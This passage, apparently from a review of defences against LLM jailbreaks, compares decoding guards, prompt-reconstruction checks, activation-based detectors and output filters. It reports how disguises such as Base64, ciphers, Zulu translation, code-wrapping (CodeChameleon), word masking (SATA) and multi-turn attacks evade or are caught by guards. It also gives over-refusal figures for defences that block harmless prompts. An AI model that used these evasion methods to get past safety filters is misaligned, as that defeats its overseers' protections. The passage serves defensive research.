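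### Defences that reconstruct the request

Another approach is to undo the disguise before judging the request. *DecipherGuard* applied ten attacks to 1,879 harmful requests, producing 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, caught 81.6% of the original requests but only 57.5% of the jailbreak versions.

The team's own guard first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the text is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. If not, it shifts the letters along the alphabet until the text looks like English. The result then goes to a copy of Llama Guard that the team fine-tuned on 940 of the jailbreak prompts.

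On the 15,032 prompts set aside for testing, the detection rate rose to 94.1%. It went from 2.6% to 98.7% for Base64, from 4.8% to 84.9% for the alphabet cipher, and from 32.7% to 76.3% for Zulu. The team also reports a combined score of 96.4%, the geometric mean of the share of attacks blocked and the share of harmless prompts allowed. This implies that the guard blocked about 1.1% of 2,000 harmless instructions, compared with about 0.1% for the original Llama Guard.

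Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The guard reached 92.3% with fine-tuning alone and 76.2% with the decoder alone. The fine-tuning prompts came from the same ten attacks as the test prompts, so the trial measures how well the guard handles the kinds of disguise it was trained on. The decoder would leave an English SATA prompt unchanged, so any protection would have to come from the fine-tuned model, which was not trained on SATA prompts.

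In *DOUBTPROBE*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that doesn't need to know the disguise in advance. A language model breaks the prompt into a structured list of its contents, the request is rewritten from that list alone, and the system compares the rewrite with the original. If a jailbreak has scattered its meaning across the prompt, some of that meaning should get lost, and the system treats the mismatch as a sign of concealment. The reasoning is that if two different requests produce the same list, a rewrite from the list can't restore the difference between them.

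A separate check reads the original prompt for harmful intent, and the system blocks the request if either check fails. With Qwen2.5-72B as the target, the success rate of the code-completion attack CodeAttack fell from 15.2% to 0.1% over 2,600 prompts. The drop is large, but the 15.2% figure is doubtful because the paper's result for one of the five equal groups of prompts would by itself put the total above 19%.

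The reconstruction was more effective than the intent check against CodeAttack, which worked 0.4% of the time against the reconstruction alone and 8.7% against the intent check alone. The trial provides little evidence about ciphers, because the undefended model never gave a harmful answer to CodeAttack's cipher prompts. Role-play was harder to stop, and DAN prompts still worked 24.9% of the time, down from 42.8%.

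Yin and colleagues also ran three attacks that revise their prompts in response to the defended system. These succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests, so the near-zero results for fixed prompts don't hold against an attacker who adapts.

SATA might or might not get past this defence. If the list included the baking sentence and the storage question but left out the instruction that links them, the rewritten request would differ from the original and the system would block it. If the list included all three, the two versions would match, and the outcome would depend on whether the intent check identified the missing word.

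### Detection from the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can also reveal a jailbreak. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on these activations to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, meaning the way it presents that goal. They first used GPT-4.1 to build a set of 6,269 prompts, varying either the goal or the framing while keeping the other the same.

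The detector FrameShield compares the framing of a new prompt with that of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It flags any prompt whose framing lies beyond the 95th percentile of the expected range, so it should wrongly flag roughly 5% of similar harmless prompts.

The better of its two versions classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, depending on which of eight open models it monitored. JBShield, an earlier activation-based method, classified between 59% and 75% correctly. The difference was large on Qwen2.5-7B (94% against 66%) but negligible on Llama 3 8B (76% against 75%). The training prompts and the main test prompts came from the same collection, so accuracy on unfamiliar attacks could be lower.

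FrameShield targets fluent prompts that keep a harmful goal but change its presentation, such as by turning it into a film script. SATA instead masks part of the goal and adds a task that has the model recover it. The detector might register that task as unusual framing, but it would register a harmless fill-in exercise in much the same way. FrameShield also needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary web interface can't use it.

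### Guards that check the answer

Masking a word in the question doesn't keep it out of the answer. Useful advice on storing bread will normally mention bread, or at least crusts and mould, so a guard that reads the answer can often judge it without working out the masked word. The guard loses this advantage if the attack also gets the model to encode its answer.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters against ten attacks, using 417 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart for each. The most relevant attack is CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and includes the decryption function in a coding task. Like SATA, it gives the model what it needs to recover the hidden words. The table shows how often each filter flagged the prompts, GPT-4o's answers and the harmless requests.

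| Filter | CodeChameleon prompts | GPT-4o's answers | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 10% | 59% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 39% | 85% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 6% |
| o3 | 97% | 95% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 0% | Not applicable | 12% |

The first two filters judge content, and both did much better on answers than on prompts. LlamaGuard missed 61% of the prompts and 15% of the answers. If those misses were independent, about 9% of cases would have passed both checks, but 13% did, so the second check was slightly less useful than the separate rates suggest. PromptGuard and InjecGuard look for attack prompts, which explains why they did worse on answers.

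Checking the answer doesn't always work better than checking the input. LlamaGuard flagged 95% of the inputs from Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns, but only 11% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge counted 43% of the attacks as successful, so at least 32% of the requests must have produced a harmful answer that LlamaGuard did not flag.

Luo and Han also found that whether it was better to check prompts or answers depended on the attack. When WildGuard checked the prompts, SequentialBreak succeeded on 23% of requests with Vicuna and 26% with GPT-3.5. When it checked the answers, the rates were 65% and 60%. For ReNeLLM, checking the answers worked better, with success rates of 38% and 35%, compared with 60% and 72% when checking the prompts. The answer check may have done worse against SequentialBreak because the attack surrounds the harmful answer with harmless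 material. The output guards also take the prompt as input, so the disguise could still mislead them.

A model's answer to a SATA prompt would usually address one question in plain words, so it should be easier to judge than an answer inside a long game. That makes output guards a promising defence against SATA, but they would still need testing on it.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. PromptGuard makes that standard easy to meet, since it flagged every harmless request too. The conclusion doesn't depend on PromptGuard alone. With GPT-4o as the target, o3 let at most 4% of any attack's prompts through both checks, but it also flagged 14% of the harmless requests and took about seven seconds per case. Developers have to choose a filter before they know which attack will come, so knowing that some filter would catch it is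 of limited use.

Checking the final answer may also come too late for an agent, a model that plans and uses tools. Mia and colleagues tested a defence called Self-Eval against TRACE, an attack on an agent's planning. Harmful final responses fell from 11.5% to zero, but 93.6% of the plans were still unsafe.

### What the defences cost

Mia and colleagues measured over-refusal for 16 defences, using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test set of requests close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. They separately ran nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 harmful requests for each attack. The table shows the CodeChameleon and over-refusal results for some of the defences.

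| Defence | CodeChameleon success, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| SmoothLLM (makes random changes to the prompt) | 60% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Self-Reminder (adds a safety instruction) | 18% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| SafeProbing (checks for harm during generation) | 4% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Paraphrase (rewords the prompt) | 0% | 33.2% | 18.8% |
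| JBShield (monitors activations) | 0% | 87.6% | 39.6% |
| Prompt Guard (classifies the prompt) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

All 16 defences increased over-refusal on Qwen, though Erase-and-Check did so by only one prompt in 250. On Llama, four of them reduced it slightly, including SafeProbing, which also stopped nearly all the CodeChameleon attacks. A strong defence against disguised requests therefore doesn't have to refuse many harmless ones. But the effect on over-refusal depends on the model. For example, Self-Reminder nearly tripled over-refusal on Llama but hardly changed it on Qwen.

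Some of the disagreement between trials probably comes from how researchers set up the defences. Prompt Guard rejected all 250 XSTest prompts here, yet Luo and Han's combination of Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard rejected only 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Llama Guard 3's results are even harder to reconcile. Yin and colleagues found that it caused refusals on 83.4% of ordinary instructions, while the figures in *DecipherGuard* imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% on a similar set. DoubtProbe's over-refusal rates, 2.2% and 1.6% on two sets of harmless requests, are therefore more informative than its large lead over Llama Guard.

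Combining defences improves protection but can block harmless prompts and slow responses. For high-security uses, Luo and Han recommend combining two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this combination cut SequentialBreak's success rate from 99.5% to 16.5% and ReNeLLM's from 92% to zero. It also blocked 8% of the harmless XSTest prompts and, in a separate timing test, added about two seconds per response. The lighter pair of Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard held SequentialBreak's success rate to 14% but left ReNeLLM's at 57%.

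Even a modest false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests were jailbreaks, a system that wrongly blocked 8% of the rest would turn away almost 8,000 harmless requests. The rate on everyday traffic should be lower than on XSTest, which deliberately uses borderline cases.

These over-refusal figures come from harmless requests in plain wording, so they don't show how often a defence blocks harmless masked prompts. A filter that blocked every fill-in-the-blank prompt would stop the MLM attack and show no false alarms on XSTest, but it would also block language exercises and word puzzles. InjecGuard may have a similar weakness. It flagged every CodeChameleon prompt but only about 46% of harmful requests in plain words, which suggests it was reacting to the format of the attack more than to the request inside. A fair test of a defence against SATA would also need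 harmless masked prompts, such as the question about storing bread.
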